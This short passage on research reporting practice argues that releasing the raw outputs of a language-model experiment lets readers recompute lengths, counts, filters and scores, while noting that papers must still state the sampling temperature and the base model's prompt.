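Readers can still judge a well-documented result without the raw outputs, but releasing them can make up for several other gaps. With the raw text, readers can measure length, count the outputs, apply a different filter and compute a new score. They can't determine the temperature or the base model's prompt from it, so the paper has to state both.
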